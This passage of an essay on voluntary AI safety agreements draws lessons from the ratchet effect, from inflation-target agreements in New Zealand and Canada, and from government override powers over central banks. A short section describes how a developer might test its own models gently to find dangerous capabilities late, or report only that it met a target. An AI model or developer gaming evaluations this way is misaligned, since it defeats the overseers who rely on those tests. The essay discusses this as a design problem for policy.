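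The models so far treat the probability of a law as fixed, but companies can lobby to lower it. Glachant (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, modelled the threat as the outcome of a contest between a green lobby and a polluter lobby, and found that agreements still improved welfare and were more efficient than a legislated quota. But Glachant (2004) found that when legislators respond to the polluter's lobbying and the agreement is hard to enforce, an agreement never reaches the best outcome for society, although it sometimes does better than the quota the lobbied legislature would pass. Hansen (1997), in *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements*, showed that an agreement can raise companies' costs and still leave society worse off.

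Companies sometimes sign agreements without much threat of legislation. Lyon and Maxwell (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, concluded that preventing legislation cannot be the only motive. But Boston College's *Evaluating the role of voluntary programs vs. the threat of environmental regulation* summarises research finding that the threat of regulation cut emissions significantly, while voluntary commitments did little.

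Whether AI developers face a credible threat of law is hard to judge. The poll that Eastland cited suggests that American voters wanted stricter rules in the autumn of 2026, but public support may not lead to a law. Even an unlikely law can motivate developers, because their effort depends on its probability multiplied by its cost. A 1% chance of a law costing 12,000 would induce as much effort as a certain law costing 120, and a law that delayed a flagship model by months could be very expensive.

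A more basic problem is that the model treats the law only as a burden on developers. A developer that already does most of what a law would require might welcome one that bound its rivals. Threatening such a developer with legislation would achieve nothing, and its signature on an agreement would be little evidence of what it had given up.

### Good results and harder targets

If safety targets are renegotiated on a schedule, developers may hold back performance to avoid harder targets in the next round. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Soviet factory managers, for example, took care not to beat their plan by much because they could expect a bigger one the next year.

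Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, worked out how much of the incentive disappears. Let a company earn a reward B for each unit by which it beats its target, and let the next target rise by a share s of that excess. An extra unit this year brings in B at once. It also raises next year's target by s, the following year's by s(1 − s), and so on in shrinking amounts, and each increase costs the company some reward. At an interest rate r, those future losses are worth Bs/(r + s) today. What remains of the reward is

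B × r/(r + s)

With yearly reviews, an interest rate of 10% and half of any excess added to the next target, the company keeps only about 17% of the reward. If reviews come every five years, the interest rate over one term is 61%, and the company keeps about 55% because the harder target arrives later.

Weitzman's planner follows a fixed formula. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, asked what happens when the planner learns from results and then sets whatever terms look best. The planner does not know which companies can produce cheaply. Suppose a low-cost company would earn 20 this round by revealing its low costs, but would lose 30 in the next round because of the tougher terms that followed. It will imitate a high-cost company. The planner can pay more than 30 in the first round to get the company to reveal its costs,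 or it can save the money and keep setting targets without knowing them.

The government would like to promise that it will not respond to a company's good results by demanding more. As in the flood plain example, nobody believes the promise, because once the government knows that the company can do better, the sensible policy is to ask for more.

In a safety agreement, the ratchet would damage the information that makes bargaining attractive. Suppose an objective allows models to leave their assigned task in one test run in a hundred. A developer that achieves one in a thousand and publishes the figure may then face an objective of one in five hundred, which leaves less room for a bad year. It could avoid the stricter objective by moving some safety staff to other work, or by reporting only that it met the target.

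The obvious remedy, fixing the objective for a long term, depends on a fairly stable technology. A five-year plan for tractors could assume that tractors would change little in that time. A five-year objective for AI signed at the end of 2021 would predate ChatGPT and still be in force today. AI objectives therefore have to be reviewed sooner, and by Weitzman's formula the company keeps less of its reward when reviews are more frequent.

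Specifying in advance which events trigger renegotiation can partly solve the problem that companies make less effort when good results lead to tighter targets. In Weitzman's model, the target can also change by an amount unrelated to the company's own results, and such changes do not discourage effort. If an objective tightens after a serious incident anywhere in the industry, or after a freely downloadable model acquires a dangerous ability, a careful developer still keeps the full benefit of its care.

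The most natural trigger for AI, a developer's model crossing a capability threshold, is less independent than these. If crossing the threshold tightens the objective, a developer that runs the test itself has a reason to test gently and find the capability late. An external evaluator would have to run the test, with enough access to the model to notice when a low score reflects a weak attempt.

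## Case histories: inflation targets agreed between ministers and central banks

New Zealand's finance minister and central-bank governor signed the first Policy Targets Agreement on 2 March 1990. It listed events that would reopen the target, and for most of them the central bank itself had to estimate whether the event was large enough to count. Over the next three decades, governments revised the agreement about a dozen times and then dropped it. Canada has had a similar agreement since 1991 and has kept its target at 2% since 1995.

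### An agreement with one person

Prices in New Zealand rose by 480% between 1974 and 1988, according to *Part IV. New Zealand* (1997), a chapter in a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study of inflation targets. Governments had tried tight monetary policy several times, but eased it when it hurt output and employment. Parliament passed the Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 1989 to end this pattern. The Act gave the Bank one objective, stable prices, and let the Bank choose its methods. Before appointing or reappointing a governor, the minister had to "fix, in agreement with that person" the targets for the term, and the two had to publish them.

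The governor, Don Brash, was surprised that the agreement would be with him rather than the Bank. The minister explained that the government could not realistically fire the whole Bank or even its board, but added, "But we sure as hell can fire you!" McDermott and Williams (2018), then Reserve Bank officials, repeat this story in their history of the system, *Inflation Targeting in New Zealand*.

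### The text of 1990

The New Zealand Gazette's *Education and Finance Notices* (1990) published the full agreement. It required the Bank to bring annual inflation to between 0 and 2% by the year ending December 1992, and keep it there until the governor's term ended in August 1993. Each of the Bank's policy statements also had to project inflation for the next five years, so people could see early whether the Bank expected to meet the target.

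The parties to New Zealand's agreement knew their measure of inflation was flawed. The consumer price index included house prices and mortgage costs, so when the Bank raised interest rates to bring inflation down, the index at first went up. They kept the index for the target because it was the practical choice, but required the Bank to build a second one that replaced these costs with an estimate of what each home would rent for. The Bank had to publish the second index every quarter and make sure that "reputable external sources" could verify the calculation.

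Apart from the government's override power under section 12 of the Act, four kinds of event could reopen the target.

| Event | How renegotiation begins | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| A gap of at least half a point between the two indices' inflation rates in 1992 and 1993 | The Bank notifies the minister, and the governor may choose to renegotiate | 30 days from the notice |
| Any change in the general sales tax, or a change in other indirect taxes that moves prices by at least half a point within a year | Automatically, if the change would directly affect inflation in 1992 or 1993; the Bank sends a written estimate | 30 days after the minister receives the estimate |
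| A significant change in export or import prices | The Bank tells the minister in writing how much it expects prices to move | 30 days after the estimate |
| A natural disaster, livestock disease or similar crisis | As for export and import prices | As for export and import prices |

Under the agreement, the Bank also could not ask for a new target on the grounds that wages or profit margins had risen faster than the existing target allowed. If the target moved up with wages, unions and employers would have no reason to settle for less.

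Suppose that the government had raised the sales tax on 1 July 1992, pushing prices up by 2%, and that inflation would otherwise have been 1.5%. Prices in December 1992 would have been about 3.5% higher than a year earlier, and the Bank would have missed its 2% ceiling because of the government's decision.

Under the agreement, the Bank would write to the minister with its estimate of 2 points. If the letter arrived on 10 July, the minister and governor would have until 9 August to set a new target. The agreement required them to allow for the direct effect of the tax, so the natural range for the year to December 1992 would be 2 to 4%, which includes 3.5%. By December 1993, both price levels compared in the annual rate would include the higher tax, so the target could return to 0 to 2%.

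Suppose that workers then won extra pay to cover the higher tax and shops passed on the cost, adding another point to prices. Inflation would reach 4.5% and the Bank would miss even the revised target, because the text did not allow for "second round effects". To avoid this, the Bank would have to tighten policy as soon as it expected the wage claims.

A safety agreement could make the same distinction. If a government changed the official test for agents leaving their authorised scope, and the new test caught twice as many cases, the parties could double the permitted rate without excusing any real decline in the developer's safeguards. Someone would have to estimate the effect of the new test. In New Zealand, the Bank was responsible for the equivalent estimate.

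### From triggers to explanations

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and oil prices jumped. The Bank had set itself an interim range of 3 to 5% for that December, on the way to the agreed target. In October it announced that the range applied to inflation excluding oil prices. The exclusion turned out to be unnecessary, since inflation including oil was 4.9%.

The National Party's election victory in October 1990 led to the first real renegotiation. Many people, including the new government, thought that lowering inflation was doing too much harm to output and jobs. In December, nine and a half months after the first agreement, the minister and governor signed a second one that extended the deadline for 0 to 2% inflation by a year, to December 1993.

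The second agreement also stopped shocks from leading to a new target. The Bank could let inflation leave the range after a listed shock, as long as it calculated and published the shock's effect. By December 1996, according to the New Zealand Gazette's *Policy Targets Agreement* (1997), the only event that could prompt renegotiation was a change in the Bank's policy tools that made its job harder. Handling shocks this way probably saved a lot of negotiating, since between 1990 and 1994 the Bank made allowances for oil prices twice, for timber prices once, and for various taxes and government charges.

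The new system had a serious weakness, because the Bank now helped define the number used to judge its success. It judged itself by "underlying inflation", which left out whatever shocks it considered significant. In the second quarter of 1995, underlying inflation was 2.2%, while inflation on the ordinary index was 4.6%. *Part IV. New Zealand* considers this the most problematic part of the arrangement, since it made the Bank's accountability look less impartial. McDermott and Williams concede that the Bank found it increasingly hard to decide what to exclude, and that people could have accused it of manipulating the figure, although few did.

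Later agreements moved away from this. The December 1999 text, reproduced in Scoop's *Policy Targets Agreement*, defined the target by the consumer price index "as published by Statistics New Zealand", the government's statistics office. It mentioned shocks only as examples. If inflation left the range, the Bank had to explain why and what it was doing about it, but it could not publish a more favourable figure as its official result.

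I don't think this is evidence against triggers in general. Inflation figures come out every quarter and small shocks are common, so an agreement that reopened after each shock would rarely be settled. Dangerous new model abilities may appear less often and matter more. But a developer that estimates its own exceptions would have the same problem as the Bank, and a worse one, because no statistics office publishes a second figure for comparison.

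### What happened when the Bank missed

Inflation of 2.2% in 1995 was above the 2% ceiling, so the government could have considered dismissing Brash. He took "full responsibility" for not acting sooner, but said the breach was temporary and he would not resign. The finance minister, Bill Birch, backed him. When the Bank was about to miss its target again in 1996, its board wrote to Birch recommending that Brash stay, and he did.

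In Walsh's model, the threat of dismissal can have the same effect as a financial penalty. New Zealand's experience is weak evidence on whether it did, because both breaches were small and nobody thought inflation was getting out of control. Keeping Brash may have been sensible, but it showed other governors that missing the agreed target would not automatically lead to dismissal.

The narrow range also pressed the Bank to react to small movements in inflation. To stay within it, the Bank had to let short-term interest rates rise above 9% and the New Zealand dollar strengthen, which hurt exporters. By 1996 several parties were campaigning on the target. Labour proposed a range of -1 to 3%, and the populist New Zealand First party wanted goals for growth and unemployment. No party won a majority in the October election, and Birch said publicly that the target could be negotiated in the coalition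 talks. On 10 December, the day the parties agreed their coalition, Birch and Brash signed a new range of 0 to 3%.

Brash had warned earlier that year that a wider range could itself raise inflation expectations. According to later Reserve Bank research cited by McDermott and Williams, long-term expectations rose after the change, though not by a statistically significant amount. They also rose immediately after the government and Bank raised the bottom of the range in 2002.

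The Bank missed its target by a few tenths of a point, and the politicians loosened the target within two years. The parties may have learned that a two-point range was too narrow for a small trading economy, or the miss may have made a firm target negotiable. I think the first explanation is closer to the truth, given how high interest rates had gone, but the public had no easy way to tell which was right.

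### Thirteen agreements in 28 years

McDermott and Williams count 13 agreements between 1990 and 2018, or about one every two years. The main changes, including those made after the remit replaced the agreement, were:

| Date | Change | Background |
|---|---|---|
| December 1990 | Deadline for 0 to 2% moves to December 1993 | New government thinks disinflation too costly |
| December 1996 | Range becomes 0 to 3% | Coalition deal after two breaches |
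| December 1999 | Bank must avoid "unnecessary instability" in output, interest rates and the exchange rate | New Labour-led government; recession after the Asian crisis and droughts |
| September 2002 | Range becomes 1 to 3%, on average over the medium term | Complaints that policy is holding back growth |
| September 2012 | Bank must focus on the 2% midpoint | Expectations had stayed near the top of the range |
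| March 2018 | Bank must also support maximum sustainable employment | Government plans to put employment into the Act |
| April 2019 | Ministerial remit replaces the agreement | A committee replaces the governor as decision-maker |
| Early 2021 | Committee must assess its effect on the government's house-price policy | Government concern about rising house prices |
| June 2023 | House prices move from the remit to a separate charter | First five-yearly review of the remit |
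| December 2023 | Employment objective removed | Parliament amends the law |

Some of these revisions changed less than they appeared to. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand regarded the 1999 wording as confirming what it already did. Its *History of the Remit and policy targets agreement* similarly reports that the Bank was aiming for the 2% midpoint before 2012. Even so, according to the Bank, writing the midpoint down had a stronger effect on what people expected.

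The New Zealand Gazette's *Policy Targets Agreement* (2018) gives a numerical range for its inflation objective but none for its employment objective. McDermott and Williams defended this because no single indicator captures how much employment an economy can sustain. For example, unemployment can fall because companies are hiring or because people have stopped looking for work. The Bank only had to explain how its current decisions supported employment.

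Michael Reddell, a former Reserve Bank official, complained on his blog Croaking Cassandra that an economics undergraduate could meet this requirement without saying much. He wanted the Bank to publish its estimate of sustainable employment and explain what its past decisions had achieved. Several objectives in a safety agreement would be more like employment than inflation. When no good number is available, a duty to explain is better than nothing, but it needs to cover past results as well as intentions.

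### Why the minister stopped asking for consent

The new committee was the practical reason for the change to a remit. A minister can agree targets with one governor before appointing them, but the members of a five-to-seven-person committee join and leave at different times, so it is unclear whose consent the minister would need or when the minister would need it again.

Reddell had other reasons for supporting the change. He thought elected ministers should be responsible for choosing the goal, and he objected that the old system made prospective governors agree to technical wording before they had the job, often with little staff advice. Under the new system, the Bank and the Treasury would publish their advice before the minister decided.

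The governor's consent may also have meant little. Governments initiated the changes of 1990, 1996 and 1999, and Brash signed all three. New governors signed the agreements of 2002, 2012 and 2018 before taking office, and presumably could not have taken office without signing. A minister who wanted a different target could choose a governor who agreed with it.

Ministers cannot choose who runs a frontier AI developer. If an agreement needs the developer's signature, the developer can block any change it dislikes until the government uses an override or passes a law. Its consent would therefore matter much more than Brash's did, which is a reason for governments to prefer a remit. But a remit binds a central bank because parliament created the bank and required it by law to follow the remit. Without such a law, a minister's remit to a private company would only be a request.

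The remit has made it easier for governments to change direction. Ministers added the house-price requirement without needing the committee's signature, and moved it out of the remit two years later. Parliament removed the employment objective less than six years after the minister and governor had first agreed it. The new remit instead added employment to the list of things in which the committee should avoid unnecessary volatility. A developer planning several years ahead would reasonably worry about such changes, and a government that had just lost an election might too.

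### Canada's five-year agreements

Canada's government and central bank still set the inflation target together. They issue a joint statement every five years, and the target rate has not changed since 1995. The 2021 statement, which the Bank of Canada has published in full, defines the target as the 2% midpoint of a 1 to 3% range and applies until 31 December 2026. The Bank may use the range to seek higher employment only while people still expect 2% inflation, and it must explain when it is doing so.

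Unlike New Zealand's first agreement, the 2021 text names no event that would reopen the target early. It also makes the government and the Bank jointly responsible for achieving the target, whereas New Zealand wanted to hold one person responsible. Sharing responsibility is fairer when government spending can push up prices, but it makes it easier for each party to blame the other if they miss the target.

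In 2022, the agreement's first and hardest year, inflation reached 8.1%, more than 6 points above the target. The Bank raised interest rates sharply, and inflation returned to 2% in the summer of 2024 without a recession or major job losses, according to the Bank of Canada's *Consulting with Canadians on the monetary policy framework*. The government did not loosen the target, and the governor, Tiff Macklem, kept his job. In November 2026 he admitted that the Bank had been too slow to see that inflation would persist, according to Head Topics' *Bank of Canada Renewed Inflation Mandate Targets Two Percent Goal*.

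This suggests that an objective can survive a very large miss if people think the body responsible is trying to return to it. New Zealand's target did not survive a miss of a few tenths of a point. But Canada had met its target fairly well for 25 years before the pandemic, and Canadians could see that much of the world also had high inflation in 2022. A new safety agreement would not have a record like Canada's.

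The Bank of Canada spent two years preparing for the 2026 renewal of its monetary policy framework. In November 2024 it held 16 meetings with 30 academics, economists, union representatives and others to help choose its research questions, according to its *Stakeholder views on the 2026 monetary policy framework renewal*. The questions it chose were how to respond to supply shocks, how to measure underlying inflation, and how monetary policy affects housing. During 2025 it spoke to members of the public in 11 cities and held a workshop with outside experts. It published a report on the consultations in June 2026.

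Many people thought official inflation figures were too low to match the prices they saw in shops, so they trusted the Bank of Canada less. When the Bank explained that raising interest rates after a supply shock could lead to job losses, people said they would accept inflation slightly above 2% to keep businesses running. Labour groups wanted an employment goal equal to the inflation target, while other groups wanted the agreement to emphasise employment less. Ljunggren reports in *Bank of Canada and government agree to keep 2% inflation target* that the final statement kept the commitment to seek maximum sustainable employment when conditions allowed.

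However, the consultation could not have changed the 2% target, because Macklem had ruled this out in August 2025, as CP24's *Bank of Canada governor will not review 2% inflation target next year* (2025) reported. He argued that the target had proved its worth. There is a good case for his decision, because a central bank that considers a higher target soon after inflation of 8.1% invites people to expect more inflation. Several groups also told the Bank that raising the target would damage its credibility. But it is odd that the body bound by the target announced what the review would leave out. If a frontier developer did the same, critics would rightly say that it was choosing its own objective.

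On 5 November 2026, the Canadian government and the Bank of Canada announced that the 2% inflation target would continue from January 2027 to December 2031. *Bank of Canada keeps 2% inflation target in mandate renewal* (Lord, 2026) reports that inflation had reached 3.1% in September and that the Bank had just raised interest rates. The Bank's web page, *Renewing Canada's monetary policy framework*, at first described the report on its research as forthcoming. The public therefore learned of the decision before it could read the full report, although the Bank had already published many of the individual papers.

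The review did change the Bank's methods. According to Libnanews' *Canada*, the Bank intends to respond sooner when a supply shock looks likely to last. It also simplified its measures of underlying inflation after economists complained that it had used too many. The Bank could have made these changes without an agreement, but the five-year deadline gave it a reason to look for them.

Canada's experience also provides little evidence about the ratchet effect. Inflation that is too low also causes problems, so a government has reason not to keep lowering the target. After 25 years near 2%, the Bank had no reason to fear that the government would demand 1%, and then zero. But fewer accidents are always better, so a government would be tempted to tighten a safety objective at each revision.

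### How long an objective should last

Britain revisits its target more often than Canada. The Bank of England Act 1998 requires the Treasury to state the target at least once a year, which the chancellor does in a remit letter. The Bank does not have to agree. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the governor must write an open letter to the chancellor explaining why and what the Bank will do about it. Mervyn King wrote the first one in April 2007, after inflation reached 3.1%.

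A central bank governor who has to write an open letter after missing the inflation target suffers little more than embarrassment. But the governor cannot choose whether to write it, because the statistics office publishes the inflation rate and anyone can check whether it has crossed the threshold for a letter. A safety agreement could require a developer's chief executive to write a similar letter after missing an objective. This requirement would be much easier to enforce than a fine, though readers would probably take less notice of later letters than of the first.

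The BBC has a much longer cycle. Its current Royal Charter, which the Crown granted on ministers' advice, runs from 2017 to the end of 2027 and defines the broadcaster's mission and public purposes. A separate framework agreement between the BBC and the culture secretary adds detail, and they can amend it during the charter's term. The charter also provided for a mid-term review, but the review could not reopen the BBC's mission or the licence fee that funds it.

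| Arrangement | Who must consent | How long the text normally lasts |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand's agreement, 1990 to 2019 | Minister and governor | One governor's term, but new governments often reopened it |
| New Zealand's remit, from 2019 | Minister alone | Review at least every five years |
| Canada's joint statement | Government and central bank | Five years |
| Britain's remit | Treasury alone | One year |
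| BBC charter | The Crown, on ministers' advice | About ten years |
| BBC framework agreement | Culture secretary and BBC | As long as the charter, with amendments |

How often a target is due for review does not determine how often it changes. Britain's chancellors could have changed the target every year, but they kept it at 2% for more than two decades after December 2003. New Zealand's agreements were supposed to last for a governor's term, but governments changed them roughly every two years. Elections and the state of the economy seem to have mattered more than the scheduled dates.

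A five-year safety objective for AI would soon be out of date. Reviewing it every year need not mean changing it every year, provided that the government usually confirms the existing objective. Alternatively, the parties could follow the example of the BBC's two documents. They could fix broad aims, such as preventing a model from helping to make biological weapons, for a long period and revise test methods and numerical limits much more often.

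### Whether the targets worked

Inflation fell in most countries that adopted a target and in many that did not. In New Zealand, underlying inflation dropped from almost 17% at the start of 1985 to about 5% by the time the first agreement was signed. The agreement cannot have caused that earlier fall, but the government's growing commitment to low inflation may have led to both the fall and the agreement.

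Ball and Sheridan (2004), in *Does Inflation Targeting Matter?*, compared seven rich countries that adopted targets in the early 1990s with 13 that did not. Inflation fell further in the countries that adopted targets, but it had also started higher there. A country with unusually high inflation in one decade will probably have lower inflation in the next, whatever it does, an effect known as regression to the mean.

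For example, suppose that every country's inflation moves 80% of the way towards 2%, with or without a target. A country that starts at 10% falls to 3.6%, and one that starts at 4% falls to 2.4%. If only the first country adopted a target, a simple comparison would give the target credit for an extra fall of 4.8 points, although it did nothing. Ball and Sheridan dealt with this by estimating

change in inflation = a + b × (1 if the country adopted a target, 0 if not) + c × (inflation at the start)

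The number b is the effect of the target after allowing for where each country began. In the example, b would be zero. After allowing for these starting points, the study found no convincing evidence that targets improved inflation, output or interest rates.

The economist Mark Gertler replied, in a comment published with Ball and Sheridan's paper, that several countries without a formal target had pursued much the same policy as those with one. If so, the study measures the value of announcing a target rather than of having a clear goal. Lin and Ye (2007), in *Does Inflation Targeting Really Make a Difference?*, used a different method, matching countries that adopted targets with similar ones that didn't, and also found no significant effect in seven rich countries. But Gonçalves and Salles (2008), in *Inflation Targeting in Emerging Economies*, applied Ball and Sheridan's approach to 36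 developing economies and found that inflation fell further, and growth became steadier, in those with targets.

One plausible explanation is that a written target helps most where people have little reason to trust the government without it. That would be somewhat encouraging for AI, since developers and governments have short records on safety. But these studies do not test whether the central bank's consent matters. Ball and Sheridan put Canada, where the Bank of Canada agrees to the target, in the same group as Britain, where the chancellor sets it. As far as I know, nobody has shown that negotiated targets worked better than those the government set alone.

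A safety agreement would raise the same problem of comparison. A government would be most likely to seek one after a bad run of incidents, and the following year might be quieter even without it. To learn whether the agreement had helped, researchers would need incident figures from before it began and from developers that had not signed.

Even strong evidence for inflation targets would apply only partly to AI developers, because a central bank is a public body with no shareholders who profit when it misses its objective. New Zealand also gave its central bank a single goal, partly because a body with several goals can excuse failure at one by pointing to its work on another. A developer would have separate objectives for cyberattacks, biological weapons and agents that exceed their authorised scope, and would still have to earn money.

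A central bank has no competitors. When interest rates in New Zealand went above 9%, exporters could complain to the Reserve Bank and campaign against its target, but they could not switch to another central bank. An AI developer that delays a model to meet a safety objective may lose its customers to a company that has not signed such an agreement.

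## How elected bodies can override an agreement

New Zealand's first Policy Targets Agreement, as printed in the New Zealand Gazette, included a clause on how a government could set it aside. If the cabinet made an order under section 12 of the Reserve Bank Act, the targets would "cease to have effect" and new ones would have to follow within 30 days. The central bank could not stop the order. Canada, Britain and Australia have comparable clauses, which differ in who may act, on what grounds, for how long and how publicly.

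### New Zealand's section 12

Section 12 of the *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 1989* let the Governor-General, on the finance minister's advice, direct the Bank to pursue any economic objective other than stable prices. The Governor-General represents the Crown and by convention follows ministers' advice, so in practice the cabinet would decide. The order, called an Order in Council, could last up to 12 months. The minister had to publish it in the Gazette and present a copy to the House of Representatives as soon as practicable, but the government did not have to give a reason or win a vote.

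If the cabinet had made an order on 1 March 1991 telling the Bank to support employment, the inflation target would have lapsed that day. The minister and governor would have had until 31 March to set new targets. The order would have ended by March 1992, and they would then have had another 30 days to agree on a target for stable prices again.

The Bank could therefore have had no target for up to a month at each end of the override. The minister would also have needed to agree on the new targets with the governor the cabinet had just overruled, and section 12 did not cover what would happen if they could not agree. The 12-month limit was not very strict either, because the cabinet could extend the order any number of times, by up to a year each time.

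The New Zealand Parliament fixed the first two problems in a rewrite of the clause that took effect in April 2019. The order had to contain a replacement remit, which the minister wrote alone. The old remit was suspended while the order was in force and resumed afterward if its term had not expired. A safety agreement would need similar rules, because a developer with no objective for a month could release a model in that time.

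New Zealand Parliament's *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 2021* (2021) keeps the override but changes some details. The minister only has to consider whether the remit needs changing before advising the cabinet to act, but the House may disallow the order. The Act also has a useful rule for deadlock over a different document, a framework for managing foreign reserves that the minister and the Bank must agree, sign, date and publish. If the minister orders the Bank to trade currencies and the framework then needs changes, both sides must try to agree them. The minister may impose the changes only after taking all reasonable steps to reach agreement.

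No government had used section 12 by 2012, and later governments changed the Bank's instructions on employment and house prices in other ways. For house prices, the cabinet used the New Zealand Government's *Reserve Bank of New Zealand (Replacement of Remit for Monetary Policy Committee)* (2021), an order made under the ordinary power to replace a remit. A government that can change the objective this easily has little need for an override.

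### When Parliament held the power

New Zealand also tried giving its legislature the power to direct the Bank. The Bank's founding law of 1933 gave the government no formal power to direct it. From 1939, the Bank had to carry out any government decision the finance minister sent it in writing. In 1950, a National government changed the law so that only the House of Representatives could direct the Bank, by resolution. Labour gave the power back to the minister in 1960, and National returned it to Parliament in 1964. The 1989 Act ended Parliament's power to direct the Bank but left Parliament the job of monitoring the Bank's performance.

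A minister can send a letter without telling anyone, but to pass a resolution a government has to propose it openly, listen to the opposition's objections and have its members vote for it. The Bank should therefore have been freer in the years when Parliament held the power.

In practice, it made little difference. Governments at the time had absolute majorities in Parliament, so they could expect to win any vote they called. They also rarely needed to call one, because the Bank could not use or change its main policy tools, such as commercial banks' reserve requirements, without the minister's approval.

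The same could happen with AI. A government that controls export licences and defence contracts can put pressure on a developer without using the override in their agreement. If only the legislature could override the objective, ministers might use that pressure instead, and the legislature would learn of the change late or not at all.

The 1989 Act closed off one such route. The finance minister could direct the Bank to buy and sell foreign currency to influence the exchange rate. If the governor thought a direction would conflict with stable prices, the Bank could refuse it until the cabinet made an order under section 12. A minister who wanted to put a cheaper dollar ahead of the inflation objective therefore had to do so publicly. A safety agreement could likewise let developers refuse private requests to weaken a safeguard until the government had used the formal override.

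### The Coyne affair and Canada's directive

Canada's experience in 1961 shows what can happen when a government cannot override its central bank. In the late 1950s, James Coyne, the governor of the Bank of Canada, kept interest rates high while unemployment was rising. The finance minister, Donald Fleming, maintained that the government was not responsible for the Bank's policy. By 1961 the government wanted to remove Coyne because of his policy, his public speeches and a dispute over his pension. Coyne refused to resign, and the law gave ministers no power to dismiss him over policy or to tell the Bank what to do.

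The government therefore introduced a bill that declared his job vacant. The House of Commons passed it, but the Senate, where the opposition Liberals had a majority, heard Coyne's side and rejected it. Coyne then resigned, having made his point. His successor, Louis Rasminsky, took the job on published terms. The Bank would be responsible for monetary policy from day to day, but a government that seriously disagreed could direct it to change course, and would then be responsible for the result. Parliament put these terms into law in 1967.

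The clause is now section 14 of the Government of Canada's *Bank of Canada Act* (1985). It applies when the minister and the Bank still disagree about monetary policy after regular consultation. The minister must consult the governor again and get cabinet approval, and can then issue a written directive "in specific terms and applicable for a specified period". The Bank must comply. The government must publish the directive at once and put it before Parliament within 15 days, or within 15 sitting days if Parliament is not sitting.

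Because a directive must be in specific terms, the minister has to say what the Bank should do, and cannot just tell it to do more for employment and then blame it if the economy gets worse. Rasminsky also expected that a governor who could not in good conscience carry out a directive would resign, which would embarrass the government and alarm investors.

The Coyne affair is only one case, and the personal quarrel made it worse. But it shows that leaving out an override doesn't stop a government from trying to get its way. Canada's government attacked the governor instead of the policy, and had to ask Parliament for a law to remove him. A government in dispute with an AI developer might go after the developer's contracts, licences or chief executive.

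### Britain's short emergency power

From 1946, the British Treasury could direct the Bank of England on monetary policy under a general power. In 1998, Parliament removed monetary policy from that power and gave the Treasury a much narrower power over it. The Treasury can still intervene in the Bank's work in other ways, and *Executive Override of Central Banks* (2020) counts four powers of direction in all.

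Section 19 of the UK's *Bank of England Act 1998* allows the Treasury, after consulting the governor, to direct monetary policy by order only if it is satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it. The order takes effect immediately but lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it. Even with their approval, it ends after three months. While the order is in force, the Bank's statutory objectives do not apply.

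The 28 days exclude any time when Parliament is dissolved or prorogued, or when either House is away for more than four days. If the Treasury made an order on the first day of a six-week recess, the order could run for ten weeks, most of the three months, before Parliament had to vote. An agreement that copied this rule for AI would do better to count calendar days and recall the legislature from recess.

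| Clause | Who acts | Ground | Longest term | Publicity and votes | What happens to the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, 1989 | Cabinet, on the finance minister's advice | None required | 12 months, renewable repeatedly | Gazette and a copy to the House | Targets lapse; new ones due within 30 days |
| New Zealand, 2021 | Cabinet, on the finance minister's advice | None required | 12 months, renewable repeatedly | Gazette and a copy to the House, which may disallow the order | Order adds or substitutes an objective; minister considers changing the remit |
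| Canada | Finance minister, with cabinet approval | Disagreement over monetary policy | No maximum, but each directive must have a set period | Gazette at once; Parliament within 15 days | Bank must follow the directive; the clause does not mention a target |
| Britain | Treasury | Public interest and extreme economic circumstances | Three months | Parliament; lapses after 28 days without approval by both Houses | Statutory objectives do not apply |
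| Australia | Cabinet, through the Governor-General | Disagreement that talks have not settled | No maximum | Both Houses receive the order and a statement from each side | Government sets the policy |

### Australia's argument over repeal

Australia came close to abolishing its override in 2024. Section 11 of its Reserve Bank Act lets the government determine policy if it cannot agree with the central bank. No government has ever used this power. An independent review recommended removing it, arguing that it put the Bank's independence at risk. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Introduction* to a Senate committee report, the review also argued that countries where governments had intervened in monetary policy had ended up with higher inflation and weaker economies.

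Parliament of Australia's *Views on the bill* summarises what the committee heard from both sides in February 2024. Gordon de Brouwer, one of the reviewers, argued that interest-rate decisions were already hard and that a standing power for ministers always set the government against the Bank. Parliament could still pass a law if it disagreed with the Bank. Luke Yeaman, a Treasury official, said that New Zealand, Japan, Sweden, the United States and the European Union had no executive override. He was wrong about New Zealand, whose 2021 Act still contains one.

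Steven Hamilton, an economist, pointed to the 1930s, when the treasurer, Ted Theodore, wanted to spend more to fight the Depression. The chair of the Commonwealth Bank, then Australia's central bank, refused to lend the government the money, and the government had no recourse. Ian Macfarlane, a former governor, thought section 11 was so politically demanding that governments would use it only in extreme cases. He warned that without it, a government in a crisis would resort to "hastily put together legislation". Canada's bill against Coyne is an example.

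Richard Denniss of the Australia Institute, a think tank, argued that repealing section 11 could make the Bank less independent. The section requires the government to give both Houses of Parliament its order, its own account of the disagreement and the Bank's account. If ministers lost that route, they might pressure board members privately. The argument is strong, but it assumes that ministers with a public route will use it, and they may prefer private pressure because it is less embarrassing.

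In November 2024, the Labor government agreed to keep its power to override the Reserve Bank to get its other reforms through the Senate. AAP's *Reserve Bank dual boards finally get green light* reports that the Greens had earlier wanted the government to use the power to force interest rates down, but Labor refused. The Parliament of Australia's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms) Act 2024* replaced only the first subsection of section 11, with new duties to keep the government informed.

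The Greens' demand shows a drawback of having an override at all. A small party whose votes the government needs can ask it to use the override as part of a bargain about something else. A developer that disliked its safety objective could lobby such a party to make that request.

### What an unused power can tell us

Supporters of these clauses say an override can affect conduct even if no one uses it. In Lohmann's model, a central bank moves some way towards the government's view to avoid being overruled. New Zealand's experience after 1939 fits this. No government ever formally used the power to direct the Bank, but the possibility of direction, along with the power to make regulations, was enough to keep monetary policy under government control.

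But a power may also go unused because using it would do too much damage. If investors would panic and the governor would resign, a government might put up with a policy it thought quite wrong, and the Bank would know this. Or the government might have easier options, such as renegotiating the target or appointing a more agreeable governor. All of these explanations would produce the same record of no overrides, so we can't tell which is right from decades of non-use in Australia or New Zealand.

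If a government made its override easier to use, and the central bank then moved towards the government's view while the economy stayed much the same, the override would probably be influencing the bank. That would be better evidence, but the Australian debate provides little of it because the power was much the same after 2024 as before.

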